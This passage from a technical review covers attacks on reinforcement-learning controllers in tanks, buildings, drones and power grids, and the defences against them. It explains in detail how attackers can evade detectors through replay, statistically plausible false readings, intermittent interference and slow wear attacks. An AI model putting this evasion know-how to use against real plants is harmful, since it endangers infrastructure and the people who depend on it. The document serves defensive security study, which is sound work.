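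A detector that summed the prediction errors and raised an alarm at 10 cm would catch the slow attack at the eleventh step. But a sensor that drifts with age or a small lasting change in the inflow would also increase the sum, so the operator would have to accept some false alarms or set the limit higher.

### Replayed and imitated readings

The replay attack described earlier works well against a deterministic policy with frozen weights. If an intruder plays back yesterday's sensor readings, the policy issues yesterday's commands again, so the log looks as consistent as it did yesterday. Searching for exact repeats would expose a crude replay, since a precise sensor on a real plant almost never produces the same sequence twice, but the intruder could add a little noise to avoid exact repeats.

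The usual remedy is a watermark, a small signal that the controller adds to its commands and that the attacker cannot recognise. (The watermarks described earlier are for proving who owns a policy.) Suppose the tank's controller adds or subtracts 0.01 from the pump speed at each step, following a secret random sequence. In the fast-responding tank from the delay example, this moves the level by 1 cm. If other disturbances move the reading by about 2 cm per step, a single step is not enough to tell whether the readings are genuine. Over 100 steps, genuine readings move in the expected direction by 1 cm on average, with an uncertainty of about 0.2 cm. Replayed readings contain the effects of an old watermark, so their average response to the new one is close to zero. The watermark makes the level somewhat less steady, and 100 steps take five hours if the controller acts every 180 seconds.

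*Fundamental Limits of Man-in-the-Middle Attack Detection in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Rani and Franceschetti, 2026) contrasts replay with the "statistical-duplicate" attack, in which the attacker knows the plant completely and generates new readings with the right statistics. If this attacker also reads each command, its simulated tank responds to the watermark just as the real one would. A watermark then helps only if part of the random signal stays hidden from the attacker, for example because the pump adds it after the command arrives. Operators can also use a moving-target defence, in which they keep changing the system so that the attacker's model goes out of date.

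### Comparing reported states with expected value

Rani and Franceschetti study an attacker that starts without a model of the plant. The attacker first records states and actions without changing anything, and builds a model from how often each action in each state led to each possible next state. It then cuts the controller off from the plant, steers the plant toward disaster, and sends the controller false states drawn from the model. The controller's commands now affect only the attacker's simulation of the plant.

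The defender has no plant model to compare with these states, because the controller learned by trial and error alone. It does have Q̂, its learned estimate of the value Q of each action in each state. For every step, the detector calculates the gap

d = Q̂(s, a) − r − γV̂(s′),

where r is the reward and V̂(s′) is the highest Q̂ available in the next reported state. One gap means little, because chance partly decides where the plant goes next. The detector therefore averages the gaps separately for each pair of state and action, and ignores pairs that have come up too rarely for the average to settle.

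If the estimates were perfect, every average would approach zero in normal operation, because the value of an action equals its expected reward plus the discounted value of what follows. If Q̂ is wrong by at most ε, the term Q̂(s, a) contributes an error of up to ε, and γV̂(s′) contributes up to γε. In normal operation, each average therefore stays between −(1 + γ)ε and (1 + γ)ε in the long run, and the detector raises an alarm when any average leaves this range. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.5, the threshold is 0.5 + 0.45 = 0.95.

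During an attack, the next states follow the attacker's model P̂ instead of the real probabilities P. This shifts the average by an amount called the value drift, whose size is

Φ(s, a) = | Σ [P(s′ | s, a) − P̂(s′ | s, a)] · [r(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)] |,

summed over all next states s′. Suppose an action leads half the time to a state worth 10 (reward and discounted future value together) and half the time to one worth 6, so that its average worth is 8. If the attacker's model gives the better state a probability of 0.9, the invented states are worth 9.6 on average and the drift is 1.6.

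The controller's own errors can cancel up to 0.95 of this drift, leaving an average of 0.65, which is below the threshold of 0.95. They can also add to the drift and raise the average to 2.55. Detection is certain only if the drift still exceeds the threshold after the largest cancellation, so Φ must be greater than 0.95 + 0.95 = 1.9. In general, the smallest drift over all pairs of state and action must exceed 2(1 + γ)ε. Rani and Franceschetti call this the "information advantage" condition and prove that their detector needs it to guarantee both detection and no false alarms, with a probability that approaches 1 as the attack continues. They use the smallest drift because the controller may visit only some of the pairs. In practice, one pair that the attacker has modelled badly can be enough to raise the alarm.

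### The race to learn the plant

The condition depends on how well the attacker has modelled the plant and how well the controller has learned its values, not on whether the attacker has the policy's weights. An attacker with a poor model of the plant would be caught even if it had stolen the weights. Eavesdropping for long enough might let an attacker avoid detection without ever seeing them. A frozen policy makes eavesdropping easier, because the attacker observes the same pairs of state and action that it will later have to imitate.

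The smallest drift is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the listening time. If it is 4 after a week of recordings, it falls to about 2 after four weeks, just above the 1.9 in the example, and to about 1 after sixteen. The controller can stay ahead of the attacker only by improving its own estimates, and Rani and Franceschetti show that its learning time must grow in proportion to the attacker's. They regard this as good news because no detector can do better than a proportional rate. But if an operator freezes the controller after training, ε stops improving while the attacker can keep listening.

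The required learning time also grows with (1 + γ)²/(1 − γ)³. This factor is about 9 for γ = 0.4 and 3,610 for γ = 0.9, so a controller that plans further ahead may need about 400 times as much experience to stay ahead of the same eavesdropper. The experiment used γ = 0.4 and a simulated walker that moved along 11 positions, earned the most reward in the middle, and took the intended step only 60 percent of the time. When the controller had five times as much training data as the attacker, its largest average settled above the threshold during an attack and below it otherwise. Across 1,000 trials for each combination of learning times, a straight line separated the mostly detected attacks from the mostly missed ones, as the theory predicts.

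With eleven positions and three actions, there are 33 averages to monitor, one for each pair. A policy that uses ten continuous sensors may never receive the same reading twice, so there is no comparable list of averages to monitor. Rani and Franceschetti leave continuous states and neural networks to future work.

The detector also misses false states that have the same value as the true ones. For the walker, positions 2 and −2 have equal value because the two sides mirror each other. An attacker could swap the sides in every report without shifting the averages, even though the walker would seem to jump across the middle. A check on the positions would catch this immediately. An attacker who had copied the controller's value estimates could search for less obvious swaps, so those estimates are worth protecting even where keeping the policy secret makes no difference.

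The guarantee holds only in the long run. In the example with states worth 10 and 6, individual gaps vary by about 2 around their mean, so it takes 400 visits to the same pair to reduce the uncertainty of the average to 0.1. If that pair occurs once in 50 steps and the controller acts every 180 seconds, 400 visits take about six weeks. During that time the attacker controls the real plant and could make a tank overflow in an hour.

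An attacker can gain more time by interfering intermittently. If it attacks a quarter of the time, it shifts the averages by only a quarter as much, so guaranteed detection requires a drift above 7.6 instead of 1.9. Rani and Franceschetti also prove that starting the attack late does not change the long-run result, but it does delay the alarm. After 10,000 normal visits to a pair, an attack with a drift of 3 would need about 4,600 more visits to lift the average above 0.95, even if the controller's own errors were zero. Averaging only recent visits would shorten the delay, but the added noise would cause more false alarms.

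### False readings with normal statistics

Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues (2022), in *Illusory Attacks*, ask when no detector could succeed, whatever it calculates from the readings and commands. Their attacker leaves the controller in charge of the real plant and alters only its observations. The attack counts as hidden if sequences of observations and actions are almost as likely under attack as in normal operation. They measure the difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

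KL = Σ p(τ) log [p(τ) / q(τ)],

where p(τ) is the probability of a sequence τ in normal operation and q(τ) its probability under attack. A divergence of zero means that the two are identical, so even an ideal detector could only guess. The attacker looks for the most harmful alterations that keep the divergence below a chosen limit. During training, it raises the penalty for unusual sequences whenever the divergence is above that limit and lowers the penalty when it is below.

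The simplest example has two starting states, a rare one (probability 1/3) and a common one (probability 2/3). The victim reads the state and chooses one of two actions, and the run ends. Without an attack, its expected return is 1. An attacker who always reports the wrong state reduces this to 0, but the rare state then appears in two thirds of the readings. After about 13 runs, the readings would on average be 20 times as likely under this attack as in normal operation.

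A "perfect illusory attack" misreports the rare state every time and the common state half the time. The victim still reads "rare" in one third of runs (2/3 × 1/2), the same as without the attack, so a detector with only the readings and actions cannot detect it, however long it runs. The expected return falls to 1/6, so this attacker loses little by concealing the attack perfectly.

An attacker who accepts a small risk of detection can mislead the victim slightly more often. If "rare" appears in 40 percent of the readings instead of 33 percent, the victim reads the true state in 27 percent of runs instead of 33 percent. The detector would then need about 300 runs, or ten months at one run a day, to reach the same odds of 20 to 1.

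These attacks need a plant with some randomness. If the tank always started at 1.0 m with a constant inflow and an exact sensor, only one sequence of readings would be normal, and any false reading would differ from it. If the inflow varies from hour to hour, a reading that is too low can look like the result of a drop in inflow. Franzmeyer and colleagues found their attacks much harder to detect automatically than earlier ones, and a small study with human participants suggested the same.

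Keeping the policy secret may matter more against Franzmeyer's attacker than against Rani and Franceschetti's. Franzmeyer's attacker doesn't need the policy's weights, but it must be able to run the policy to learn how the victim reacts to each false reading. It also sees the plant's true state and can use the whole history, while the victim cannot measure its real reward during operation. As in the tank, a second sensor outside the attacker's control would help. Franzmeyer and colleagues conclude that software may not be enough without protection in the hardware and the wider system.

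### A year of readings from a building

*A Novel Bifurcation Method for Observation Perturbation Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Broda-Milian, Dagdougui and Al-Mallah, 2024) tested whether false readings would look plausible in data from real buildings. In the paper's simulation, a learned controller charged and discharged one building's battery once an hour for a year. The controller's 31 inputs included recorded weather, electricity prices and the battery's charge. One of the paper's controllers cut electricity use to 88 percent of what the building would draw without it.

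An attack that tried to force the worst possible action raised consumption to 327 percent, but it changed the reported temperature by several degrees at every step, which any operator could see. Attacks that only tried to change the action succeeded about 99 percent of the time but barely raised consumption, to between 91 and 93 percent. The team's own method is meant to fall between these two, by making the controller discharge when it would have charged and vice versa.

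A restricted version of this attack produced readings that looked plausible. It changed most inputs by at most 3 percent of their range, did not change the clock or the solar output, and kept every value within its normal limits. Keeping values within those limits reduced the damage by more than a third, but without that restriction the attack could produce negative readings for sunlight.

The team compared the year's false readings with the true ones, using a statistical test of whether two sets of samples come from the same source. The test did not tell them apart, even though the attack raised consumption by nearly 10 percent. When the team applied the same test to the change from each hour to the next, it clearly distinguished the false readings, because the attack calculates each hour's alteration separately, whereas the weather outside changes gradually. The attack's stealth therefore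 depends on whether the detector checks the readings or the differences between them.

Even the failed test would not alert an operator quickly, because it pooled a year of data and compared it with the true readings, which an operator under attack would not have. Of the individual hourly changes, 97.6 percent were within the normal range.

The attack in these tests was white-box. The team also tried a black-box version that, like Inkawhich's snooping attack, works through an imitation of the controller. They concluded that changes above 3 percent of an input's range are statistically detectable in this simulation. The table compares the two attacks on three controllers:

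| Controller | Extra consumption under the white-box attack at 3% (percentage points) | Change at which the black-box attack cancelled the savings |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, 20 fixed charging levels | 2.5 | 13% |
| PPO, any charging level | 10.4 | 5% |
| SAC, any charging level | 8.5 | 6% |

(SAC is another common training algorithm. The paper's text attributes the 5 percent to the controller with fixed levels, which must be a slip, since it gives 13 percent for that controller elsewhere.)

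Without the weights, the attacker could cancel the savings only with changes that a detector could find, so keeping the weights secret did make the attack harder to hide in this experiment. But the comparison exaggerates the difference, because even the white-box attack did not quite cancel the savings at 3 percent. The black-box attack also calculated each change in one step, while the white-box attack used 100. More steps might have helped, although Inkawhich and colleagues found no such benefit in games. Random noise had no significant effect on consumption even at 20 percent, so the imitation clearly contributed to the black-box attack's effect.

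Restricting the controller to fixed charging levels gave the best protection against both attacks, with almost no loss of normal performance. A small change to the inputs often leaves this controller at the same level, whereas a controller that can choose any level responds at least slightly to every change.

### Slow wear on a mixing plant

An attacker who wants to wear out equipment can spread the damage over weeks. *Baiting AI* studied this using the partly informed attacker described earlier, on a physical test plant that pumps two liquids into a mixing tank, much like dosing in water treatment. A conventional Siemens controller ran the plant, and only the attacker used learning. One learned policy chose when to interfere and for how long, and a second chose which messages to delay. Their shared reward weighted disruption at 0.55 and avoiding detection at 0.45. The team trained both policies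 in simulation and then tried them on the plant.

The slow version of the attack delayed messages by at most 150 milliseconds, and a more aggressive version by at most 400. The slow version caused an average error of 3 percent in the controlled quantities over 100 runs, and the aggressive one 9 percent. In the tuning tests, the chosen slow version also increased the equipment's operating cycles by 7.9 percent and reduced throughput by 4.1 percent.

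Five neural networks watched the network traffic for anomalies. The table shows their recall, the percentage of attack periods that they flagged. "Knowledge" here means knowledge of the detector, since the plant had no learned policy to protect:

| Detector | Random delays | Slow attack, no knowledge | Slow attack, partial knowledge | Slow attack, full knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet | 84.4 | 69.8 | 28.2 | 0.06 |
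| CNN | 95.6 | 69.2 | 31.3 | 0.05 |
| ResNet | 99.4 | 69.8 | 31.4 | 0.10 |
| LSTM | 91.1 | 69.6 | 36.9 | 0.10 |
| Transformer | 96.6 | 69.4 | 31.7 | 0.09 |

Attacks were much easier to detect when the attacker did not know the detector. All five networks almost always missed an attacker with full knowledge of it, while an attacker with no knowledge set off an alarm in about 70 percent of attack periods. The networks flagged the uninformed attacker equally often whether it attacked cautiously or aggressively.

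With a recall of 70 percent, the networks would probably flag a wear attack in one of its first few periods, since such an attack lasts through many. But only about 51 percent of the alarms in this test were genuine, compared with 82 to nearly 100 percent in the test with random delays. If half the test periods contained an attack, the networks flagged normal periods about as often as attacked ones, so the alarms would not have helped an operator tell them apart.

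The attack alone is unlikely to explain so many false alarms in normal traffic. *Baiting AI* used new detectors with different inputs for the final tests and also changed the process, which may explain much of the difference. The drop from the random delays to the slow attack without knowledge is therefore uncertain evidence of the attacker's skill. The differences between the three levels of knowledge are more informative because they are large and appear in every network.

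Training the detectors on these attacks helped only partly. Against the slow attack, recall rose to 43–50 percent when the attacker had partial knowledge and to 5–7 percent when it had full knowledge. When the attacker had no knowledge, recall stayed near 70 percent, and the share of alarms that were genuine rose to about 60 percent.

The study left out detectors that check physical rules, such as whether a tank's level rises while its filling valve is open. It also did not test whether counting valve movements would reveal the attack. A 7.9 percent increase is hard to notice in an hour of network traffic but might show up in a month of maintenance records, if the recipes and production volume stayed the same and the attacker could not alter the count.

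## What each protective measure covers

An alarm does not stop a tank from overflowing, so operators also need measures that prevent an attack or limit its damage. Each of these measures either stops the attacker from observing the controller's behaviour, influencing its readings or commands, or predicting its responses well, or stops the plant from reaching a dangerous state.

### Secret weights and encrypted control

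Keeping the weights secret makes a policy's responses harder to predict. The attacker cannot compute exact gradients and, if the operator also protects the training files, cannot use the critic. In the building simulation by Broda-Milian and colleagues, an attacker without the weights needed larger, more detectable changes to cancel the controller's savings. But secrecy does not hinder someone who freezes a reading, reports the maximum number of false cars or works from a substitute model. It requires little beyond access controls and encrypted storage, although outside auditors then need special arrangements for white-box tests.

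A digital signature on the weights file lets the controller reject an altered file, so an intruder cannot easily install a different policy. The signature does not protect against false sensor readings, because the genuine policy still responds to them.

Encrypted control hides the signals as well. Ordinary encryption protects a reading on its way to the controller, which has to decrypt it before calculating an action. Homomorphic encryption lets the controller do arithmetic on numbers that stay encrypted. The tank's formula simplifies to 0.8x − 0.3, which needs only multiplication and subtraction, so the sensor can encrypt the level x, the controller can calculate the result without holding the key, and the pump can decrypt it. An intruder on the controller's computer sees neither the level nor the pump speed.

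Clipping to between 0 and 1 is neither a multiplication nor an addition, so the pump would have to do that step itself. A neural network has a comparable step at almost every neuron. Designers must approximate these steps with polynomials or use heavier encryption, and both take computing time. A heating controller that acts every 180 seconds has more time for this than a drone does.

Encryption that lets the controller calculate with encrypted readings may also let an intruder do so. For example, an intruder who adds an encrypted −0.3 to the encrypted level makes the tank settle 30 cm too high without learning the level. Encrypted control therefore limits what an attacker can see, but it needs a separate check to limit tampering.

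### Authenticated and redundant sensors

Message authentication lets a controller check readings that arrive over a network. The sensor and the controller share a secret key. The sensor uses the key to calculate a short code from each reading and a running message number, then sends all three. The controller repeats the calculation and rejects the message if the codes differ, so an intruder without the key cannot change a reading unnoticed. The controller can also use the message number to detect replays, and a timestamp to detect delays longer than it tolerates. The attacker in *Baiting AI* held messages back by at most 150 milliseconds, which might be within that tolerance. The operator has to distribute and replace the keys, and many older industrial devices cannot do the calculation.

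Authentication confirms which device sent a reading, but the reading may still be wrong. If someone warms a thermometer by hand, it sends the false temperature with a valid signature. *ARMOR* (Dash, Chan and colleagues, 2025) lists physical attacks that mislead a drone's sensors with false GPS signals, sound, magnetic fields or laser light. In each case the error enters before the sensor produces its reading.

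Redundant sensors can catch some of these errors. If two level sensors disagree, there is a problem, but the readings don't show which sensor is wrong. With three exact sensors, the controller can use the middle reading, which stays correct if the attacker falsifies any one of them. In general, outvoting s false sensors takes a total of 2s + 1 sensors measuring the same quantity. A good plant model can reduce that number, because it can also predict the level from recent pump speeds and the inflow. Extra sensors cost money and need maintenance, and they add little security if they share a weakness, as with three GPS receivers on one drone that would all receive the same false signal.

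### Limits on queries and released logs

An attacker can query a controller in a working plant only as fast as the controller runs, so explicit query limits matter more for copies of the policy, such as one on a vendor's test server. If that server accepted 1,000 queries a day, Xiao and colleagues' pixel-by-pixel method would need two weeks to estimate the gradient for one camera image. For a policy with ten sensor readings, the same method would need only 20 queries, so any limit loose enough for legitimate testing would allow it. Returning only the chosen action, without the scores of the alternatives, withholds some information and has little downside.

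Withholding logs makes it harder for an attacker to imitate the policy or model the plant, but it also hampers contractors and researchers. The benefit is uncertain because Fan and colleagues' attack generally worked as well with recordings of other controllers for the same task, and an intruder on the plant's network can make new recordings. Logs of start-ups, faults and emergencies probably deserve the most protection, because an eavesdropper might have to wait years to record the same situations.

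### Training against false observations

Robust training tries to ensure that a small false change in the observation cannot produce a badly wrong action. In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) do this with a method called state-adversarial regularisation, which adds a penalty to the training objective. For a policy with one output, the penalty at state s is

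max over ŝ in B(s) of [μ(ŝ) − μ(s)]² / (2σ²).

B(s) is the set of false observations within the perturbation budget, μ(s) is the policy's average action, and σ is the spread of the random variation around that average. At each state it visits, the training program searches for the false observation that would change the action most, then adjusts the policy's weights to make that change smaller. A weighting factor balances the penalty against the task reward.

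In the tank example, an attacker with a budget of 5 cm can change the pump speed by 0.04 if the gain is 0.8. A gain of 0.4 halves that change and cuts the penalty to a quarter, so training with the penalty favours a lower gain. The drawback is that when the inflow rises and the pump has to run at 0.7, the tank settles at 1.5 m with the lower gain, compared with 1.25 m with the higher one.

If a false reading persists, the lower gain only makes the level rise more slowly, because the final error is the same at any gain. The penalty limits how much each action changes, but the harm to the plant also depends on how the actions add up.

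Zhang and colleagues prove a limit on the total loss. Under the worst attack within the budget, the policy's value falls by at most αD. D is the largest difference between the action probabilities with a true and a false observation, on a scale from 0 to 1, and

α = 2[1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] · R,

where R is the largest possible reward in one step, ignoring its sign. With γ = 0.99, α is about 19,800R. The value can only lie between −100R and 100R, so the theorem rules nothing out unless D is below about 1 percent. It explains why smoother policies should be safer, but it gives little assurance about any particular one.

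In tests on simulated robots, the attackers had the defended policy's weights. For a hopping robot, the strongest of five attacks cut the ordinary controller's reward from 3,168 to 734, and the best regularised controller's from 3,523 to 1,403. The improvement was much larger for a humanoid robot, where the regularised controller still earned 6,074 under attack, compared with 884 for the ordinary one. Simply training under attack backfired, as a hopping robot trained with false observations in half its steps earned only 174 even when it was not attacked.

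A later paper, *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021), tested the same defence against an attacker that learns by trial and error. This attacker needs no gradients, but it has to run the defended policy many times in its environment while it trains. The table also includes Inkawhich and colleagues' snooping attack, which works through a substitute:

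| Robot | Ordinary, no attack | Ordinary, learned attack | Regularised, no attack | Regularised, snooping attack | Regularised, learned attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,167 | 636 | 3,705 | 2,509 | 1,076 |
| Walker2d | 4,472 | 1,086 | 4,487 | 3,928 | 2,908 |
| Ant | 5,687 | −872 | 4,292 | 4,079 | 2,511 |
| HalfCheetah | 7,117 | −660 | 3,632 | 3,616 | 3,028 |

The regularised controllers kept at least 68 percent of their reward under the snooping attack, but as little as 29 percent under the learned one. Someone who tested the defence only with substitutes would have overestimated it. The table also shows that the defence can lower reward even without an attack, since the regularised HalfCheetah then earned about half as much as the ordinary one.

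The 2021 paper proposes alternately training the attacker and the controller, so that the controller keeps training against new attacks. It also recommends giving the controller a memory, because a sequence of observations can reveal information that a single false observation hides. In a small grid world, a policy with eight memory states almost eliminated the attacker's effect.

### A voltage controller trained under attack

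Power companies keep the voltage on local networks within limits by adjusting transformers, capacitors, batteries and solar inverters. In *Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control*, Chung and Zhang (2026) trained a policy to make these adjustments once an hour on a simulated network with 123 connection points. They trained two more versions while falsifying the voltage readings in part of the training. For one they used FGSM, which calculates each false reading in a single step along the gradient, and for the other they used PGD, which refines it over 20 steps.

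The table shows the number of voltage violations over 50 simulated days. A violation is a voltage more than 5 percent above or below normal at one connection point in one hour.

| Controller | No attack | FGSM attack | PGD attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 650 | 3,000 | 5,437 |
| Trained against FGSM | Not reported | 0 | 257 |
| Trained against PGD | Not reported | 0 | 0 |

The ordinary controller's reward fell further under FGSM (to −23.3) than under PGD (to −20.0), although PGD caused far more violations. A study that reported only the reward would have wrongly ranked FGSM as the more harmful attack.

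Training against PGD removed every violation in these tests and slightly improved the reward without an attack. Some of that gain may be unrelated to security, because Chung and Zhang may have compared the hardened controllers with a poorly trained one. The ordinary controller broke the limits 650 times even without an attack, and it learned more slowly than the other two. The PGD-trained controller still made more device switches under FGSM (8.7 an hour) than under PGD (6.2), so an attacker who wanted to wear out the switches might prefer FGSM, the weaker attack.

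The attacker in these tests had the hardened policy's gradients, but it used the same two methods, with the same settings, as in training. It chose each false reading to make the next action look bad, without planning ahead. Chung and Zhang did not train a new attacker against the finished controller, the kind of test that exposed weaknesses in the regularised robots. The zeros therefore show resistance only to two known attacks, and a different attack might succeed.

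### ARMOR and attacks on a drone's sensors

Dash and colleagues designed ARMOR for physical attacks on a drone's sensors, which message authentication cannot stop. During training in a simulator, one network, the teacher, receives the sensor readings and information available only in simulation: which sensor is under attack, how strongly and for how long. It compresses this into 20 numbers, and the flight policy learns to act on them. A second network, the student, then learns to produce nearly the same numbers from the last 200 sets of sensor readings alone. The finished drone uses the student and the flight policy.

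The design is meant to keep false readings from determining the policy's estimate of the system's state. A drone that has just flown north at constant speed cannot suddenly be 20 m further east, so a network that receives recent history as input can learn to discount a reading that shows such a jump.

In simulated flights with attacks on five kinds of sensor, ARMOR completed about 88 percent of missions and never crashed. RARL, a controller trained against a learning adversary, completed 83 percent and also never crashed. The gap widened when the false GPS position drifted slowly, with ARMOR completing 81 percent of missions without any crashes, while RARL completed 63 percent and crashed in 18 percent. A mission counted as complete if the drone ended within 5 m of its goal, which is generous for a drone that has to land on a small pad.

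Dash and colleagues also trained controllers on attacks against one sensor and tested them on others:

| Trained on | Tested on | ARMOR: completed / crashed | RARL: completed / crashed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPS | Gyroscope | 60% / 0% | 0% / 60% |
| GPS | Gyroscope and accelerometer | 50% / 10% | 0% / 75% |
| Gyroscope | GPS | 70% / 5% | 5% / 70% |
| Gyroscope | GPS and accelerometer | 55% / 8% | 5% / 80% |

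The results on unfamiliar attacks are the most useful to an operator, who cannot know in advance which sensor an attacker will choose. On these attacks, ARMOR lost much of its reliability but rarely crashed, whereas RARL mostly failed.

All the attacks followed preset patterns, and none adapted to ARMOR. An attacker who knew the design could look for false histories that the student network accepts as normal. The results come from one simulated drone. Salehi and Pattabiraman's tests with false motor commands showed that the protection is specific to sensors.

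### Certified bounds

A certified bound is a mathematical proof that no false observation within the budget can move the action outside a stated range, whereas a test can only show that particular attacks failed. The simplest way to compute such a bound is to pass a range of inputs through the network layer by layer, tracking the smallest and largest value each neuron could produce.

Suppose a small network calculates the tank's pump speed as 1.6x − 0.8x − 0.3, where x is the level reading in metres and each of the first two terms has its own neuron. The expression simplifies to 0.8x − 0.3. If the true level is 1.0 m and the reading may be off by up to 5 cm, the first neuron's output is between 1.52 and 1.68, and the second's is between 0.76 and 0.84. Combining the extremes gives a pump speed between 0.38 and 0.62.

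That range is correct but too wide. The real extremes are 0.46 and 0.54, because both neurons receive the same reading, so its error cannot be high for one and low for the other. The overestimate grows as a network gets deeper, and methods that give narrower ranges take more computing time. Zhang and colleagues used one such method, convex relaxation, in one version of their training, so that the penalty became an upper limit on how much the action could change.

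A controller can do well in tests and still have no certificate. One of Zhang and colleagues' regularised agents for the game Pong kept a perfect score of 21 under attack, yet their analysis could not certify any of its actions. The analysis may have been too loose, or an attack that nobody tried may succeed.

The certificate holds even against an attacker who knows everything about the policy, which no test can guarantee. But it bounds each action separately, and only for attacks within the assumed budget. A pump held at 0.38 when the inflow requires 0.5 will eventually flood the tank, even though every action is within the certified range. To protect the plant, an engineer has to combine the bound with a model of how the water level changes over time.

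### Shields and the sensors they read

A shield checks each action and replaces those that would break a safety rule, so it removes the premise that a mistaken policy can drive the plant into danger. One common design measures how far the plant is from its limit and allows the remaining margin to shrink only gradually. If h is the margin, each action must satisfy

h(next) ≥ (1 − c) · h(now),

for some c between 0 and 1. The shield leaves the policy's action alone if it meets this condition and otherwise applies the closest action that does. Engineers call h a control barrier function.

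Suppose the tank's rim is at 1.2 m, c is 0.2, and a pump speed 0.1 below the matching speed of 0.5 raises the level by 10 cm in one step. At 1.1 m the margin is 10 cm, so the level may rise by at most 2 cm and the pump must run at 0.48 or more. If a faulty policy outputs 0.3, the shield applies 0.48.

Now suppose the shield reads the same level sensor as the policy, and an attacker makes that sensor read 0.3 m low. The true level is 1.1 m, but the reading is 0.8 m:

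| Step | True level (m) | Reading (m) | Policy asks for | Shield applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10 | 0.80 | 0.34 | 0.42 |
| 2 | 1.18 | 0.88 | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| 3 | 1.24 | The tank has overflowed | | |

The shield corrects the policy at both steps, but the tank still overflows because the shield calculates a margin that is 30 cm too large. Dash and colleagues doubt shields and barrier functions under sensor attacks for the same reason, since the unsafe action appears to lie within the safe limits. The shield can also cause harm itself if the sensor reads too high, because it may empty a tank that was in no danger.

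In *Secure Safety Filter*, Tan, Sundar and colleagues (2025) showed this failure on a real drone that had to stay inside a square 6 m wide. An ordinary safety filter let the drone leave the square when they replaced one position signal with a constant, scaled it down or shifted it by 1.5 m. Random noise did not make the drone leave.

The remedy is a filter that does not rely on any single sensor. It assumes that the attacker controls at most a given number of sensors. For each combination of sensors that could then be genuine, it uses recent readings, recent commands and a plant model to work out which states are possible. The action must be safe for all of these states. If two sensors in the tank read 1.1 m and 0.8 m, both levels would be possible, and the filter would apply at least 0.48, which is safe for either. With this filter, the drone returned to the square and stayed inside it under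 all four attacks.

The guarantee holds against an attacker who knows the filter, as long as the plant model is accurate, the attacker controls no more sensors than assumed, and a safe action exists at every step. The attacker may be able to break the last condition. Suppose the tank's level must also stay above 0.7 m, and the false sensor reads 0.5 m. If that reading were true, the pump would have to run at 0.46 or less to let the tank refill, but if the true level is 1.1 m, it must run at 0.48 or more, so no speed is safe in both cases. Tan and colleagues' drone stops in the air when this happens, but many plants have no equally safe way to pause. *Safety of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* (2024), by some of the same researchers, derives conditions under which a safe action always exists for plants with linear equations and enough redundant sensors.

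The experiment was less demanding than the theory. The second set of sensor signals was an exact software copy of the first, and the team falsified one of the two sets with four preset patterns. Two independent sensors would disagree slightly even without an attack, which would make the filter more conservative.

### A shield for a controller nobody can inspect

The shields above need a plant model. In *Robustness to Adversarial Attacks in Learning-Enabled Controllers*, Xiong, Zhu and colleagues (2020) built a shield without one and without access to the policy's weights, which suits an operator who has bought a sealed product. They ran the controller in simulation and searched near its normal path for states from which it later failed. They then trained a detector to recognise such states and a backup policy to escape from them. The shield uses the original controller until the detector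 recognises one of these states, then switches to the backup.

They tested 20 controllers for simulated robots, vehicles and aircraft in two ways. They first took attacks on the original controller and counted how many the shield stopped. Then they repeated the search against the controller and shield together and measured how many fewer unsafe states it found. Five of the results show the range:

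| Controller | Attacks on the original stopped | Fewer unsafe states in the new search |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoid robot (PPO) | 91.9% | 22.9% |
| Hopping robot (PPO) | 97.8% | 28.0% |
| Four-legged robot (DDPG) | 94.3% | 93.6% |
| F-16 flight control (PPO) | 96.4% | 96.7% |
| Pendulum (DDPG) | 100% | 100% |

The new search most closely represents an attacker who knows about the defence. For the humanoid, it removed most of the apparent protection because it found states other than those from the earlier search, which the shield had learned to handle. The shield still protected the flight controller and the pendulum against the new search. It changed the average reward by about 6 percent.

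These attacks moved the robot slightly, as a bump in the ground might, and left its sensors accurate. The results therefore support using this shield against disturbances in shared surroundings, but they do not apply to false sensor readings, which would mislead the detector and the backup policy as well. Xiong and colleagues also point out that their method offers no guarantees, because the robot cannot recover from some states and the detector may miss dangers that the search did not find.

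### Conventional backups and manual control

Many plants use a conventional controller as the backup. Its behaviour is well understood, and an attacker gains nothing by studying the learned policy once the backup has taken over. However, the backup still needs accurate sensor readings. Dash and colleagues tested a hybrid that uses a learned policy in unsafe zones and a conventional PID controller elsewhere, and it crashed in 15 to 60 percent of flights, depending on which sensor was attacked.

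The rule for switching also needs protection. In the Darmstadt factory, an attacker who can falsify the buffer tank's temperature reading can hold it at 60 °C to keep the learned policy in control regardless of conditions in the tank, or set it to 90 °C to trigger a switch to the fixed rules.

A conventional controller can also run the plant permanently while the policy has only a small role, as in Garcés and colleagues' design, where the policy adjusts the controller's gains. They tested such designs under false data and blocked messages, and found the best resilience when the training reward favoured a steady fall in the current and accumulated error. One of their resilience measures needs careful reading because it equals 1 minus the ratio of the error after recovery to the error before the attack, so a controller that returns exactly to its earlier accuracy scores zero. Limiting the gains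 does not correct a constant false reading.

A backup that shares nothing with the control network offers the strongest protection. A float switch wired directly to the pump's power supply starts the pump at a fixed height, regardless of the policy, the sensor line or the shield's software. It works without knowledge of the attack, but it enforces only the limit its designer chose. While the liquid level stays below that height, an attacker can still waste energy, spoil a product or wear out the pump. Frequent trips can also halt production.

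Manual control removes the policy from the loop. A person has time to take over at Yokkaichi, where operators used to set the valves by hand, but not on a drone that needs several new commands a second. The operator must also notice the attack, have trustworthy readings and keep enough practice to run the plant unaided. Attacks on learned controllers are harder to notice because even the controllers' normal behaviour can look wrong, as it did to the Yokkaichi operators.

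### What official guidance and law ask for

In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the Australian Cyber Security Centre and partner agencies in other countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. The agencies advise operators to understand the risks of AI, decide whether a task needs it, set up governance and testing, and build in human oversight and failsafes. The guidance covers a system's input data and decisions as well as the model. Its emphasis on failsafes suits defense against attackers who don't need access to the weights. But the guidance is voluntary and includes no test that a controller must pass with falsified readings.

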